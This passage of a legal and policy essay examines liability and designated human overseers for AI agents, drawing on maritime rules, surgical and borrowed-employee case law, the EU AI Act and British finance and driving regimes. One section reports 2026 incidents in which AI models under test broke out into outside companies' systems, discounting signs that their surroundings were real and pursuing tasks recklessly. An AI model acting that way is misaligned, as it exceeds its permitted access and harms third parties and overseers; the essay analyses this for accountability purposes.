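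On the shipping model, the designated person could now take the matter to the managing director but could not stop the agent, which might cancel the orders that night. The retailer's designated person therefore needs a power that the ISM Code does not give, the power to have an agent put into its safe state. A ship has less need for someone ashore to intervene, because its qualified master has the legal authority to act cautiously and would be risking his or her own life by not doing so. The retailer's night manager, by contrast, may be a junior employee who is afraid of the buying director.

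This power should be narrow. The designated person could tell the night manager to stop the agent, or stop it directly if nobody answered, but could not give the agent any other instruction. Otherwise the retailer would have two people running the same agent, much as Deepwater Horizon had two people in charge. The agent would stay in its safe state until a director chosen by the board had read the designated person's reasons and decided in writing whether to restart it, so the company would lose money if the director ignored the warning.

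The designated person will sometimes stop an agent over a harmless error in the log. The shelves will be half empty for a day, and the buying director will want someone to blame. The ISM Code does not protect a designated person from dismissal for such a mistake. At the retailer, only the board should be able to dismiss the designated person, and it should have to give its reasons to a regulator. The protection would cover stops and reports made in good faith, but not incompetence. It should also cover a decision not to renew a fixed-term contract, which is an easy way to remove someone without dismissing them. It would not stop colleagues from leaving the designated person out of meetings, and no rule is likely to prevent that entirely.

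The designated person would need practical ways to reach the board, beyond a reporting line on an organisation chart. These could include a regular meeting with the directors, without the buying director in the room, and the right to telephone one of them at any hour. The minutes should record each warning and the board's answer. If the supplier later sued, its lawyers could ask for those minutes, which would give the directors a reason to take the warnings seriously.

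The designated person's own legal duty should be to report faults by set deadlines. They might have to report a serious fault to the board within 24 hours, and to the regulator within a week if the board had not dealt with it. This duty is narrower than the British duty to ensure proper provision for a ship, and fairer, because sending a report is within the person's control. They would breach it by hiding a warning, but would not be responsible if the board ignored a warning they had reported promptly.

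The qualifications could allow several routes into the job, as the IMO's do. A former software engineer might do it well if they learned how the shops order stock, and so might a former buyer who learned to read an agent's log. Either would need enough standing to give a board unwelcome news.

The job could still become paperwork. After a year, the retailer's designated person might be approving forms for 300 agents and sending the board a quarterly report that nobody reads. An auditor who checked only documents would find no problem. A better auditor would pick three old warnings and follow each one from the person who sent it to the decision that resolved it, noting how long this took and whether anything changed. The auditor could also ask the night managers who the designated person is. British inspectors normally expect to see an emergency drill when they audit a ship, and the auditor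 could similarly ask to watch someone stop a running agent.

Some of the paperwork is worth keeping, because a memo that the directors ignored may be the supplier's best evidence against them, even though it did not prevent the loss. Forms do harm when they take up time the designated person needs to read logs and talk to the people who use the agents.

The number of agents will probably be the hardest limit on this arrangement. The Australian regulator allows several people to share the work in a very large fleet, as long as they apply the safety system consistently. A retailer could start more agents in a week than most shipping companies have ships, but could not sensibly hire designated persons at the same rate. One person could perhaps watch twenty agents that can cancel orders, make payments or delete records, and leave those that draft product descriptions to their users. Someone would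 have to review this division whenever an agent's permissions changed, because an agent that drafts descriptions might later be allowed to change prices.

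## Tort law when several firms control the same worker or AI agent

The retailer's night manager and its designated person cannot give orders to staff at the integrator, the developer or the logistics firm, whose mistakes may contribute to the same loss. Operating theatres have a similar problem, because the surgeon is in charge of people who often have other employers. American courts once dealt with this by treating the surgeon as the captain of a ship. Many later went back to asking who employed or controlled each person.

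### The surgeon as captain

In December 1943 an obstetrician delivered a baby by caesarean section at the Jewish Hospital in Philadelphia. He had asked the hospital for a particular intern to assist him and take care of the child. The mother, Mrs McConnell, was bleeding heavily and needed all his attention, so he handed the baby to the intern. The intern was supposed to put one or two drops of silver nitrate, a caustic drug that prevents infection, into each eye and then rinse it. According to a nurse, he squirted in far too much and didn't rinse the eyes for at least five minutes. The girl lost her right eye, and her left was permanently scarred.

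Her father sued the surgeon on her behalf and his own. He argued that the surgeon was liable because the intern had been working under him, though he did not accuse the surgeon himself of doing anything wrong. The trial judge dismissed the claim, but the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ruled in *McConnell v. Williams* (1949) that a jury should decide it. The test was who had the right to control the intern's work, including how he did it, when he made the mistake. The surgeon had testified that everyone in the room had to obey him, and the majority compared him to a captain in charge of everyone on board. A jury could therefore find that the hospital had lent the intern to the surgeon for the operation, which would make the surgeon liable for the intern's negligence.

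The decision was narrower than the phrase "captain of the ship" suggests. It did not make surgeons automatically liable for everyone in the operating room, and it did not cover nurses who later looked after the patient on the ward. It also filled a gap in the law of the time. The hospital was a charity, and Pennsylvania did not make charities pay for their employees' negligence, so without the surgeon the family could have claimed only from the intern. A shipowner normally pays for the crew's negligence, but here the law exempted the hospital, which most resembled the owner, and placed liability on the surgeon as captain. A dissenting judge objected that the surgeon had neither hired nor paid the intern and could not dismiss him.

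Pennsylvania's judges later took a broad view of control. In a 1961 case, an injection by a hospital's anaesthesia staff went wrong while the surgeon, Dr Kaplan, was elsewhere. According to Counsel Stack's *Rockwell v. Kaplan*, he testified that he would tell an anaesthetist to stop if necessary and that the anaesthetist would have to obey. The court treated this as evidence that he had control, whether or not he exercised it. An opposing opinion in Cetient's *Rockwell v. Kaplan* pointed out that the hospital hired, paid and directed the anaesthesia staff, and that Kaplan heard about the incident only around noon, more than two hours later.

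The retailer's designated person needs the power to stop an AI agent, but a sensible employee would refuse that power if, under that reasoning, it made them liable for everything the agent did. A law that requires someone to be able to stop an agent should therefore make clear that the ability alone does not make that person liable.

### Why courts cut the doctrine back

Norvin Lewis had his gallbladder removed at a county hospital in Wisconsin in November 1993. Two of the hospital's nurses counted the surgical sponges four times and thought they had them all, but one was still inside him. The surgeon found it when he operated again in January. Both sides agreed the surgeon had not been negligent. The trial judge nevertheless held him liable as "captain of the ship", responsible for everything.

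Wisconsin's highest court disagreed. Justice Wilcox explained in *Norvin Lewis v. Physicians Insurance Company of Wisconsin* (2001) that the doctrine had given patients someone to sue while charitable hospitals were immune. Once courts abolished that immunity, patients could sue the hospital, which chose the nurses, wrote the sponge-counting procedure and could insure against their mistakes. Growing specialisation had also reduced the surgeon's control over the operating room. Pennsylvania itself had abandoned the doctrine in the 1970s, and Wilcox listed eight other states whose courts had rejected or limited it.

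One of them was Texas, where another surgeon was sued over a sponge count done by nurses. The jury declined to find that he had borrowed the nurses from the hospital. In its 1977 opinion, published by Justia, the court said that the jury's answer would have settled any non-medical case, and it saw no reason for a special rule for doctors. LSU Law Center's *Hospital Employees* likewise treats the sponge count as a task the hospital controls, even in the operating theatre.

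The change reduced the amount Lewis could recover. Because the county owned the hospital, state law capped its liability at $50,000, while his damages came to $150,000. The court acknowledged that this was harsh but would not make an innocent surgeon pay the difference, partly because doctors might then avoid public hospitals. Moving liability from a person to an organisation is fairer to the person, but it helps the victim only if the organisation has to pay enough.

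California has kept a limited version of the doctrine. Its standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 510. Derivative Liability of Surgeon* (2023), makes surgeons responsible for the negligence of people under their supervision and control who are actively taking part in an operation. The state's appeal courts disagree about whether the doctrine should survive. In 1982 one court thought it unrealistic to assume that a surgeon directly controls everything in the theatre, but in 2006 another replied that a helpless patient reasonably expects the surgeon to look after them. The patient's helplessness is a good reason to have someone watch over the whole operation, but it does not explain why that person should pay for a miscounted sponge when the nurses' employer can.

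### Borrowed workers and workers with two employers

The ordinary rule on borrowed employees, which the Texas judges preferred, also applies outside hospitals. The leading English case is *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins and Griffith (Liverpool) Ltd*, which the House of Lords decided in 1946. A harbour board hired out a crane and its driver to stevedores, who load and unload ships. The stevedores directed the crane's work but not how the driver handled the controls. He drove carelessly and injured a worker, and the board remained liable as his usual employer. If the accident had resulted from how the stevedores chose to use the crane, they would have been liable instead.

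Under the hire contract, the driver was the stevedores' employee. According to Brightmine's *Employment law cases*, such a term cannot affect liability to the injured person. This precedent is useful for AI agents because a developer and a deployer may agree between themselves who "operates" an agent without asking the people it might harm.

For almost two centuries English lawyers assumed that only one employer could be vicariously liable for a worker's mistake. The Court of Appeal dropped that assumption in 2005, in a case about a flood at a factory owned by Viasystems. Viasystems had hired a contractor to install air conditioning (RICS, *Viasystems (Tyneside) Ltd v Thermal Transfer (Northern) Ltd and others*, 2005). The contractor passed the ducting to a subcontractor, which obtained fitters and their assistants from a labour supplier. One assistant, working under the overall supervision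 of the subcontractor's fitter, crawled through a duct and damaged the sprinkler system (CMS Law-Now, *Recent Health and Safety cases round-up*, 2006).

The trial judge held only the labour supplier liable. The Court of Appeal held the subcontractor liable as well, because both firms had control over the assistant. XpertHR's *Employer's liability* summarises the test as identifying the negligent act and then asking whose responsibility it was to prevent it. Sometimes the sensible answer is both employers. Building Law Monthly's *Dual Vicarious Liability Is Legally Possible* says shared liability is likely to arise mostly where one firm hires workers from another and both keep some control over them. In *The Catholic Child Welfare Society and others v Various Claimants* (2012), the UK Supreme Court later applied shared liability to a religious institute whose members had abused children at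 a school that other organisations ran.

The two employers in the Viasystems case each had to contribute half of the damages. Mondaq advised contractors to use their contracts to pass this risk to someone else. The injured party can still claim from either firm, but the final cost may fall on whichever firm had the least bargaining power.

### Liability for the whole loss

A duty is non-delegable if the person who owes it remains responsible for it even after carefully choosing someone else to do the work. At the hearing in Lewis's case, the question arose whether the surgeon had such a duty to remove every sponge. Chief Justice Shirley Abrahamson explained that this duty would have made the surgeon liable for a nurse's negligence even if he had taken all reasonable care himself. The court did not decide the question because neither side had argued it in writing. A legislature could give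 a deployer a similar duty to ensure that its agent cancels orders only for a good reason. The retailer, as the deployer, could not then defend itself by proving that it had chosen a reputable integrator.

Several people can also be at fault for the same harm. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays can ask the others to contribute. Wilcox described an earlier Wisconsin case in which three doctors studied X-rays of a broken arm together and agreed on the wrong treatment. The family doctor objected to being liable alongside a more experienced colleague he had called in, but the jury had found all three negligent and the court upheld the verdict. The rule did not help Lewis, because it requires each defendant to be at fault and his surgeon was not.

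In *Summers v. Tice* (California, 1948), two hunters fired carelessly at the same time, and a shot injured a third man, who could not tell whose gun it came from. The court allowed him to recover damages from both. Under this approach, each defendant is liable for the whole injury unless he proves that he did not cause it.

Joint liability protects the victim when one wrongdoer is bankrupt or impossible to find, because the others have to cover the missing share. But it can be hard on a firm that was only slightly to blame, since a developer 5 per cent at fault could have to pay all the damages if the other three firms had no money. Claimants would therefore have a reason to sue the richest firm first, whatever its part in the accident.

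### Who has to explain

A patient under anaesthetic may not know what happened. Joseph Ybarra went into a California hospital in 1939 to have his appendix out. He woke with a sharp pain near his previously healthy right shoulder and later developed paralysis there. Two doctors who examined him thought an injury had caused it. Ybarra sued several of the doctors and nurses who had treated him, some of whom worked independently and some for the hospital's owner. They argued that he could not show which of them had hurt him, or with what.

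In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), Chief Justice Gibson ruled that the doctors and nurses who had treated Ybarra had to explain his injury. He relied on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets a court infer negligence from an accident that would not ordinarily happen without it. The rule normally applies when one defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm. Gibson relaxed that requirement because the doctors and nurses had the evidence and could otherwise defeat the claim by staying silent. Everyone who had controlled Ybarra's body, or anything that might have injured him, had a "burden of initial explanation". Those who gave a convincing explanation could still avoid liability.

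The rule is harsh on a nurse who did nothing wrong but saw nothing, because she has no explanation to offer. Gibson limited the decision to patients who suffer unusual injuries while unconscious during treatment, and left open how far it might extend.

The supplier in the purchasing-agent case is in a similar position. It knows that its orders disappeared overnight, but the four firms hold the records that could show why. Requiring the firms to explain would be fairer than requiring the nurse to, because a firm can have its agent record everything the agent does. A firm that chose not to keep such records would have less reason to complain that it couldn't explain what happened.

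### An AI agent is not an employee

Vicarious liability requires someone who has committed a wrong, such as a careless employee, and an AI agent cannot fill that role. Solicitors Journal explains that, in most countries, only a human, a company or another legal person can owe a duty or pay damages. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of leading legal practitioners and academics, published a non-binding statement on liability for AI under English law. The Taskforce found vicarious liability difficult to apply directly to AI systems, although an employer can still be liable for harm an employee causes by using AI at work.

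This matters when every human involved was careful. If one of the retailer's human buyers had misread a message and cancelled good orders, the retailer would have been liable for the buyer's carelessness even if its managers had done everything right. When an agent makes the same mistake, no employee has misread anything, so the supplier has to find a human who was careless earlier, perhaps in letting the agent cancel orders without approval.

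Gabison and Xian (2025) write in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that American law already recognises negligent selection, for which a firm may be liable if it chooses an unsuitable agent, and negligent supervision, for which it may be liable if it fails to watch the agent properly. They think negligent supervision fits better once an agent starts choosing other agents, since the firm did not select those itself. A court would still have to decide how much supervision is reasonable. If the retailer had tested the purchasing agent thoroughly and checked its work every day, the supplier might lose.

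Applied to AI agents, the borrowed-employee test surprisingly places liability on firms that don't supervise the agent from day to day. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the human decides what an agent should achieve and the agent decides how. In the Mersey Docks case, the stevedores decided what the crane did but were not liable, while the driver's usual employer was liable for how he drove it. By analogy, the retailer would not be liable, and the loss would fall on the integrator or the developer, who shaped how the agent works. Yet the retailer can take away the agent's power to cancel orders at any time. The test in the Viasystems case works better because a court can ask whose responsibility it was to prevent the cancellation without first deciding who the agent's "employer" is.

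### What the new laws change

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, explains that it bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not make anyone liable by itself, and a defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that another firm was to blame.

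Srinivasan argues that AB 316 assumes a single AI system and becomes unclear when agents from several companies interact. In the purchasing-agent case, the retailer used the purchasing agent, so it could not blame that agent's autonomy. But the retailer might argue that the logistics firm's agent caused the loss, and that it never developed, modified or used that agent. The logistics firm could argue the same about the purchasing agent. Even if a court rejected both arguments, AB 316 would not determine how much each firm should pay.

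The European Union's new Product Liability Directive strengthens the liability of manufacturers. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. According to Solicitors Journal, it expressly treats software and AI systems as products and makes their manufacturers strictly liable for damage from a defect. The claimant has to prove the defect but not the manufacturer's carelessness. The integrator might count as the manufacturer of the finished agent, and the developer as the manufacturer of a component.

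The Directive would not help the supplier. It compensates individuals, mainly for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It could help someone whose house burned down because an agent mismanaged the heating, but a company that lost money on cancelled orders would need another legal basis for its claim. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, amid renewed calls for legislation.

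The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in the US Congress in early December 2026, would go further than AB 316. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This could give the supplier a claim against the US developer, depending largely on what "unintended" means. The retailer wanted its agent to cancel orders after failed deliveries, but the agent cancelled this one because it wrongly believed the delivery had failed. If the integrator's instructions had caused that belief, a liable developer would be paying for the integrator's mistake unless it could recover the money.

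### The test incidents of 2026

Several accidents in 2026 harmed outsiders who had no contract with the firm behind the AI. In July, OpenAI's agent escaped into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions presented the tests as simulations, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed incidents with their own models, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

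In some ways these cases are simpler than the purchasing-agent case. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so no separate deployer could share the blame. A misconfigured test is also a kind of human mistake that negligence law handles well. If a contractor had set up the test for a developer, a court could ask, as in the Viasystems case, which of them should have prevented the connection.

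Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. If a human tester had behaved that way, the tester's employer would probably have been vicariously liable. A model's recklessness has no such legal effect, so the victim would have to prove that people at the developer were careless. If the misconfiguration had been a reasonable mistake, the victim might recover nothing, even though the model had ignored warning signs that a careful human would have noticed.

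Not all of the new rules would fill this gap. AB 316 would stop a developer from using the model's autonomy as a defence in cases covered by the law. The Product Liability Directive offers little, because the victims were organisations and testing a model does not put it on the market. The SAFE AI Act's clause fits these incidents much better than it fits the purchasing-agent case, because the developer is the only firm that could have prevented the harm.

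American law has not settled who is liable for the actions of a rogue AI agent. In August, *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) found no clear answer. By October the White House favoured lawsuits over new rules as a way to keep AI safe, but experts doubted that existing law covered rogue agents, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports. These requests matter because a developer holds evidence about its test that the victim cannot obtain alone.

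### Should liability be strict?

Strict liability would remove the need to find a careless human. Gabison and Xian describe the economic case for placing this liability on the companies that provide agents. Users may be unable to detect or correct a defect, so the provider can often prevent the accident more cheaply. Providers object that they cannot predict what customers will do with an agent, and so cannot estimate the risk they would be taking on.

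A discussion paper that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in May 2026 also considered strict liability. Supporters value it for compensating victims and making the outcome more certain. According to Solicitors Journal, critics fear that it would discourage firms from using agents and would treat careful and careless firms alike. Both kinds of firm would pay the same for the same accident, but careful firms should have fewer accidents, which weakens the second criticism.

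The harder question is which firm should be strictly liable. Suppose that requiring a human to approve cancellations would cost the retailer 50,000 euros a year and cut the yearly chance of a 4 million euro loss from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. This would reduce the expected loss by 160,000 euros a year, so a retailer liable for the loss would require approvals. If only the developer were liable, the retailer would have much less reason to do so. But the integrator might be able to achieve the same reduction for 10,000 euros by correcting the agent's instructions. Making the retailer strictly liable would lead to this cheaper fix only if the retailer knew about the fault and could pay the integrator to correct it, or could recover its losses from the integrator afterwards.

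Strict liability for developers will probably have to come from legislatures. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would have to prove negligence in how a company tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its system. Calo thinks negligence liability could still encourage better precautions, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks leading developers are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility, but firms that host or deploy their models may deserve a share. She adds that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. A mass cancellation of good orders might justify a similar inference, though it would not show which of the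 four firms was at fault.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI largely resembles traditional products and that tort law needs refinement, not an overhaul. Judges already deal with uncertain causes in medical cases, where a patient might have got worse even with good treatment. He also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This classification matters in American law because courts usually hold manufacturers strictly liable for manufacturing defects but often judge a design by whether a reasonable alternative existed. His proposal would help a claimant who could trace a mistake to poor training data, but not if the model worked properly and the agents' interaction caused the loss.

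Yao focuses on the record of what the user and the agent did. A court would look for the point where the agent departed from the task its user had authorised. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised it to seek access to the event but not to make that payment. In the purchasing-agent case, the departure is less obvious because the retailer had given its agent the power to cancel orders. A court would have to decide whether that power covered a cancellation based on an unchecked report.

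Srinivasan wants legislators to choose a rule for agents that interact across companies. They could adopt joint and several liability, make each firm pay in proportion to its fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible unless that developer proves otherwise. The presumption would give a victim an obvious firm to sue. But the purchasing agent has both a model developer and an integrator, so the law would have to specify which one counts as its developer. She also considers reliable records essential, since a court cannot divide fault among agents without knowing what they sent each other.

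### Dividing the 4 million euros

The supplier's simplest claim may be for breach of contract, because the retailer ordered the goods. Tort law matters if the contract allowed the retailer to cancel, if the retailer cannot pay, or if the retailer tries to recover money from the other firms. Many legal systems are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses through negligence claims, but this example assumes a new law that lets the supplier claim this loss from the firms that controlled the agents.

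Lawmakers might first extend the Viasystems rule to AI. The cancellation caused the harm, and both the retailer and the integrator could have prevented it. The retailer had let the purchasing agent cancel orders without approval, and the integrator had set up how the agent interpreted transport reports. The supplier could recover the full 4 million euros from either firm, but if the court divided the cost equally, each would end up paying 2 million.

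Alternatively, a court might combine joint and several liability with the burden of explanation from Ybarra's case. All four firms would then have to account for what their systems did. Suppose the developer produces tests showing that its model can tell a full sailing from a failed delivery when it has clear instructions, and the court releases the developer. The logistics firm cannot explain why its agent released every remaining booking without asking a human. The court might then assign 40 per cent of the fault to the retailer, 35 per cent to the logistics firm and 25 per cent to the integrator.

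The last column below shows what happens if the integrator is bankrupt and the court divides its unpaid share between the other two in proportion to their fault. All amounts are in millions of euros.

| Firm | Viasystems rule | Joint liability after explanations | Joint liability if the integrator cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| German retailer | 2.00 | 1.60 | 2.13 |
| Dutch integrator | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
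| Singapore logistics firm | 0 | 1.40 | 1.87 |
| US developer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for the supplier | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

If each firm owed only its own share, the integrator's bankruptcy would cost the supplier 1 million euros. Under the Viasystems rule, the supplier would still receive the full 4 million, but the retailer would have to pay all of it.

Joint liability after the firms have given their explanations is better for a loss of this size. It reaches the logistics firm, which would pay nothing if the court looked only at who controlled the purchasing agent, and it lets the developer clear itself. Each firm's percentage share would be a matter of judgement, though, and the firms would probably spend a lot arguing about it. If the loss were 40,000 euros, examining four companies' records could cost more than the claim is worth. An equal split between the retailer and the integrator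 would be rough but cheaper, and the supplier would not have to wait years for its money.

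## Rules that already require a named person for automated systems

Joint liability determines who pays after a loss such as the supplier's 4 million euros. Regulators of AI, finance, roads and aviation have written rules that apply before anything goes wrong, and some require an identified human to oversee an automated system or the part of a business that uses it. The rules differ in who must be named, who appoints that person, what that person can order, what that person risks and who pays for any harm.

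### AI rules in Europe, Singapore and the United States

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a named human. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to natural persons who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer therefore cannot give the job to a department or to another AI system. But deployers can organise the work as they like, so three employees could share the oversight of one system without anyone recording who was in charge at a given moment.

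Another article requires the system's provider to design it so that overseers can override or stop it. The deployer must suspend a system that may be dangerous and inform the provider and the authorities. The Act does not specify whether an overseer's "authority" includes stopping the system against a manager's wishes. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, but the Act itself sets no penalty for the overseer.

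These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The duties generally do not cover a system already in use before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission must also publish guidelines on applying Article 26.

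The requirement would probably not apply to the German retailer's purchasing agent, because ordering stock is not one of the listed uses. The retailer would need a competent human to oversee an agent that chose which job applicants to interview, but not to oversee the purchasing agent, even though the purchasing agent can cost a supplier millions in one night.

Singapore's guidance covers agents for any purpose but is voluntary. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) makes deployers and the humans who oversee agents accountable for what the agents do. It suggests dividing the work among senior leaders, product teams, cybersecurity staff and users. Under the framework, each agent should have its own identity, tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent, so a firm could follow that advice without naming a human for any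 of its agents.

Some firms go further. PwC Singapore uses agents to draft parts of internal reports, and a "use case owner" remains accountable for how staff use the application and for making sure humans oversee it. Dayos, a software company, sorts its IT helpdesk requests by risk. Its agent resolves about 60 per cent of them without an engineer, mostly simple matters such as password resets, and a designated reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. An engineer must approve the agent's proposals for another 30 per cent, and the agent does not handle the riskiest 10 per cent.

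IMDA gives more practical advice on oversight than Article 26. It recommends measuring how often human overseers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take to respond. An overseer who approves every request within two seconds is probably not reading them. If the system cannot reach a supervisor, it should refuse the action by default, much like the safe state adapted from the MASS Code.

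US Senator Mark Warner's discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would regulate agents that consumers send to shop, post or manage accounts on large online platforms. It would require an agent's provider to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The provider will usually be a company, although CyberScoop reported that people could use the bill to establish human ownership of agents. A human would have to register only when running an agent for their own use.

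The draft places the duty to act with ordinary care on the agent itself. The provider would have to take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and a "pattern or practice" of violations would count as the provider's own. A provider that took reasonable precautions might therefore face no consequences for one expensive mistake. The draft is stricter about sub-agents. An agent could not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's express permission, and the second agent would owe the user the same duties.

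Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face, and the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority. According to the summary by Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), the draft leaves part of that problem to the FTC, which would develop proposals to prevent harm to businesses from fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes by agents.

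### Senior managers in British finance

Britain's financial regulators have more experience of holding named individuals accountable. In 2013 a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had escaped personal responsibility for failures by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms.

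A firm proposes someone for each senior role, and a regulator normally has to approve them before they start. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, so if the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can look up who managed that part of the business. It can fine or ban that manager only if it proves that they failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped this before the regime began.

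The manager must pay the fine personally because the rules forbid the firm from paying it. The firm is responsible for compensating customers. The regime therefore separates punishment from compensation more clearly than any of the AI rules do.

A regulator can fine an individual executive even when another company supplies the technology. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform built and run by SABIS, a company in the same banking group. The platform failed at once, and many customers could not use their accounts. Regulators later fined TSB £48.65 million, and the bank paid customers £32.7 million in redress. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620.

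The PRA penalised Abarca, who had not built the platform, for relying on SABIS's assurances that it was ready without doing enough to check them. A similar rule would fit the purchasing-agent case well. The retailer's buying director cannot inspect the developer's model, but could reasonably ask the Dutch integrator how the agent had performed when a sailing was full, and insist on seeing the test results.

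### Has the regime changed behaviour?

The PRA published its own evaluation of the regime in December 2020, based largely on surveys and interviews. About 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved how individuals behaved. This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because the firms were answering their own regulator and the survey measured their opinions, not how often managers prevented harm. There was also no comparable group of large British banks outside the regime.

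Critics say the regulators have rarely punished anyone. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, but the fine concerned his own conduct, not how he ran part of the bank. They did not fine Abarca, for failing to take reasonable steps in managing an area, until seven years after the regime began. The regime's defenders reply that managers now document their decisions and ask more questions because they know whom the regulator would investigate. That may be true, but managers who keep careful records mainly to protect themselves do not necessarily run a safer bank.

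The regime also costs money. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* says the government aims to halve the regime's regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability "robust". It is pursuing this cut just as banks begin to give AI agents more work.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, said in September 2025 that it would rely on existing rules, including this regime, and planned no extra ones for AI. More than 75 per cent of British financial firms were already using AI, according to JD Supra's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the regulators for waiting to see what happened. It wanted the FCA to explain by the end of the year how far senior managers must go to satisfy themselves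 that an AI system is safe. In its reply, the FCA pointed to guidance it had issued in 2024 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), led by FCA executive director Sheldon Mills, gave a fuller answer in July 2026. Its evidence included focus groups, a survey of more than 5,000 consumers, and responses from firms and consumer groups. One in five British adults was already open to letting AI make financial decisions for them.

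The FCA's Mills Review places the human's role on a five-point scale. An operator uses AI as a tool, a collaborator works alongside it, and a "consultant" receives advice from AI and decides. An approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared, and an observer only monitors what the AI does within agreed limits. According to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), none of the respondents wanted to change the accountability model itself, and the review found that it still works well for the first three roles.

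The Mills Review predicts more difficulty with approvers and observers. It states that firms and individuals remain accountable even when parts of a model's behaviour are "outside their direct control" (quoted in Slaughter and May, *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with a test of reasonable steps, because managers can take only the steps available to them. If a developer changes a model overnight, the reasonable step may have been to insist on notice of changes, or not to use that model at all. The FCA planned to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026.

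The retailer's agent would fall in the difficult part of the scale with or without a night manager. The night manager who approves cancellations counts as an approver. In the original case, where the agent cancelled the orders alone, the buying department was at most an observer.

### Self-driving cars in Britain and Germany

British road law moves responsibility from a person to a company when a car drives itself. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for each type of self-driving vehicle before the government authorises it. This company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", is often the manufacturer or the software developer. It must be of good repute, have enough money to meet its obligations, and keep the vehicle safe for as long as it is in use.

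The person in the driver's seat of a self-driving car is the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, this person cannot be convicted of offences that arise from the way it drives. The car can prompt them to take over, but it must give them enough time. If they ignore the prompt, they lose their protection when that time runs out. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts. Where a vehicle needs nobody in the driver's seat, a licensed company must oversee the journey.

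Under the Act, the regulator can fine the authorised company, order it to correct a fault or withdraw its authorisation, but the company is not convicted of dangerous driving in the user's place. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) is therefore a little too simple when it describes the manufacturer or developer as directly liable for offences that result from how the vehicle drives. The Act also provides for the company to nominate an individual who answers for the safety information it gives the government, though this person does not answer as a driver.

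Under an earlier British Act, passed in 2018, the vehicle's insurer pays the injured person first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible, so the injured person doesn't have to wait for a decision about fault. The government announced in 2025 that it planned to implement the 2024 Act's full system in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how well it works.

Germany also requires a human supervisor. A 2021 law allows driverless cars in approved areas if a "technical supervisor" can intervene remotely. The supervisor must be a natural person, and the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that operates it, must ensure that someone fills the role.

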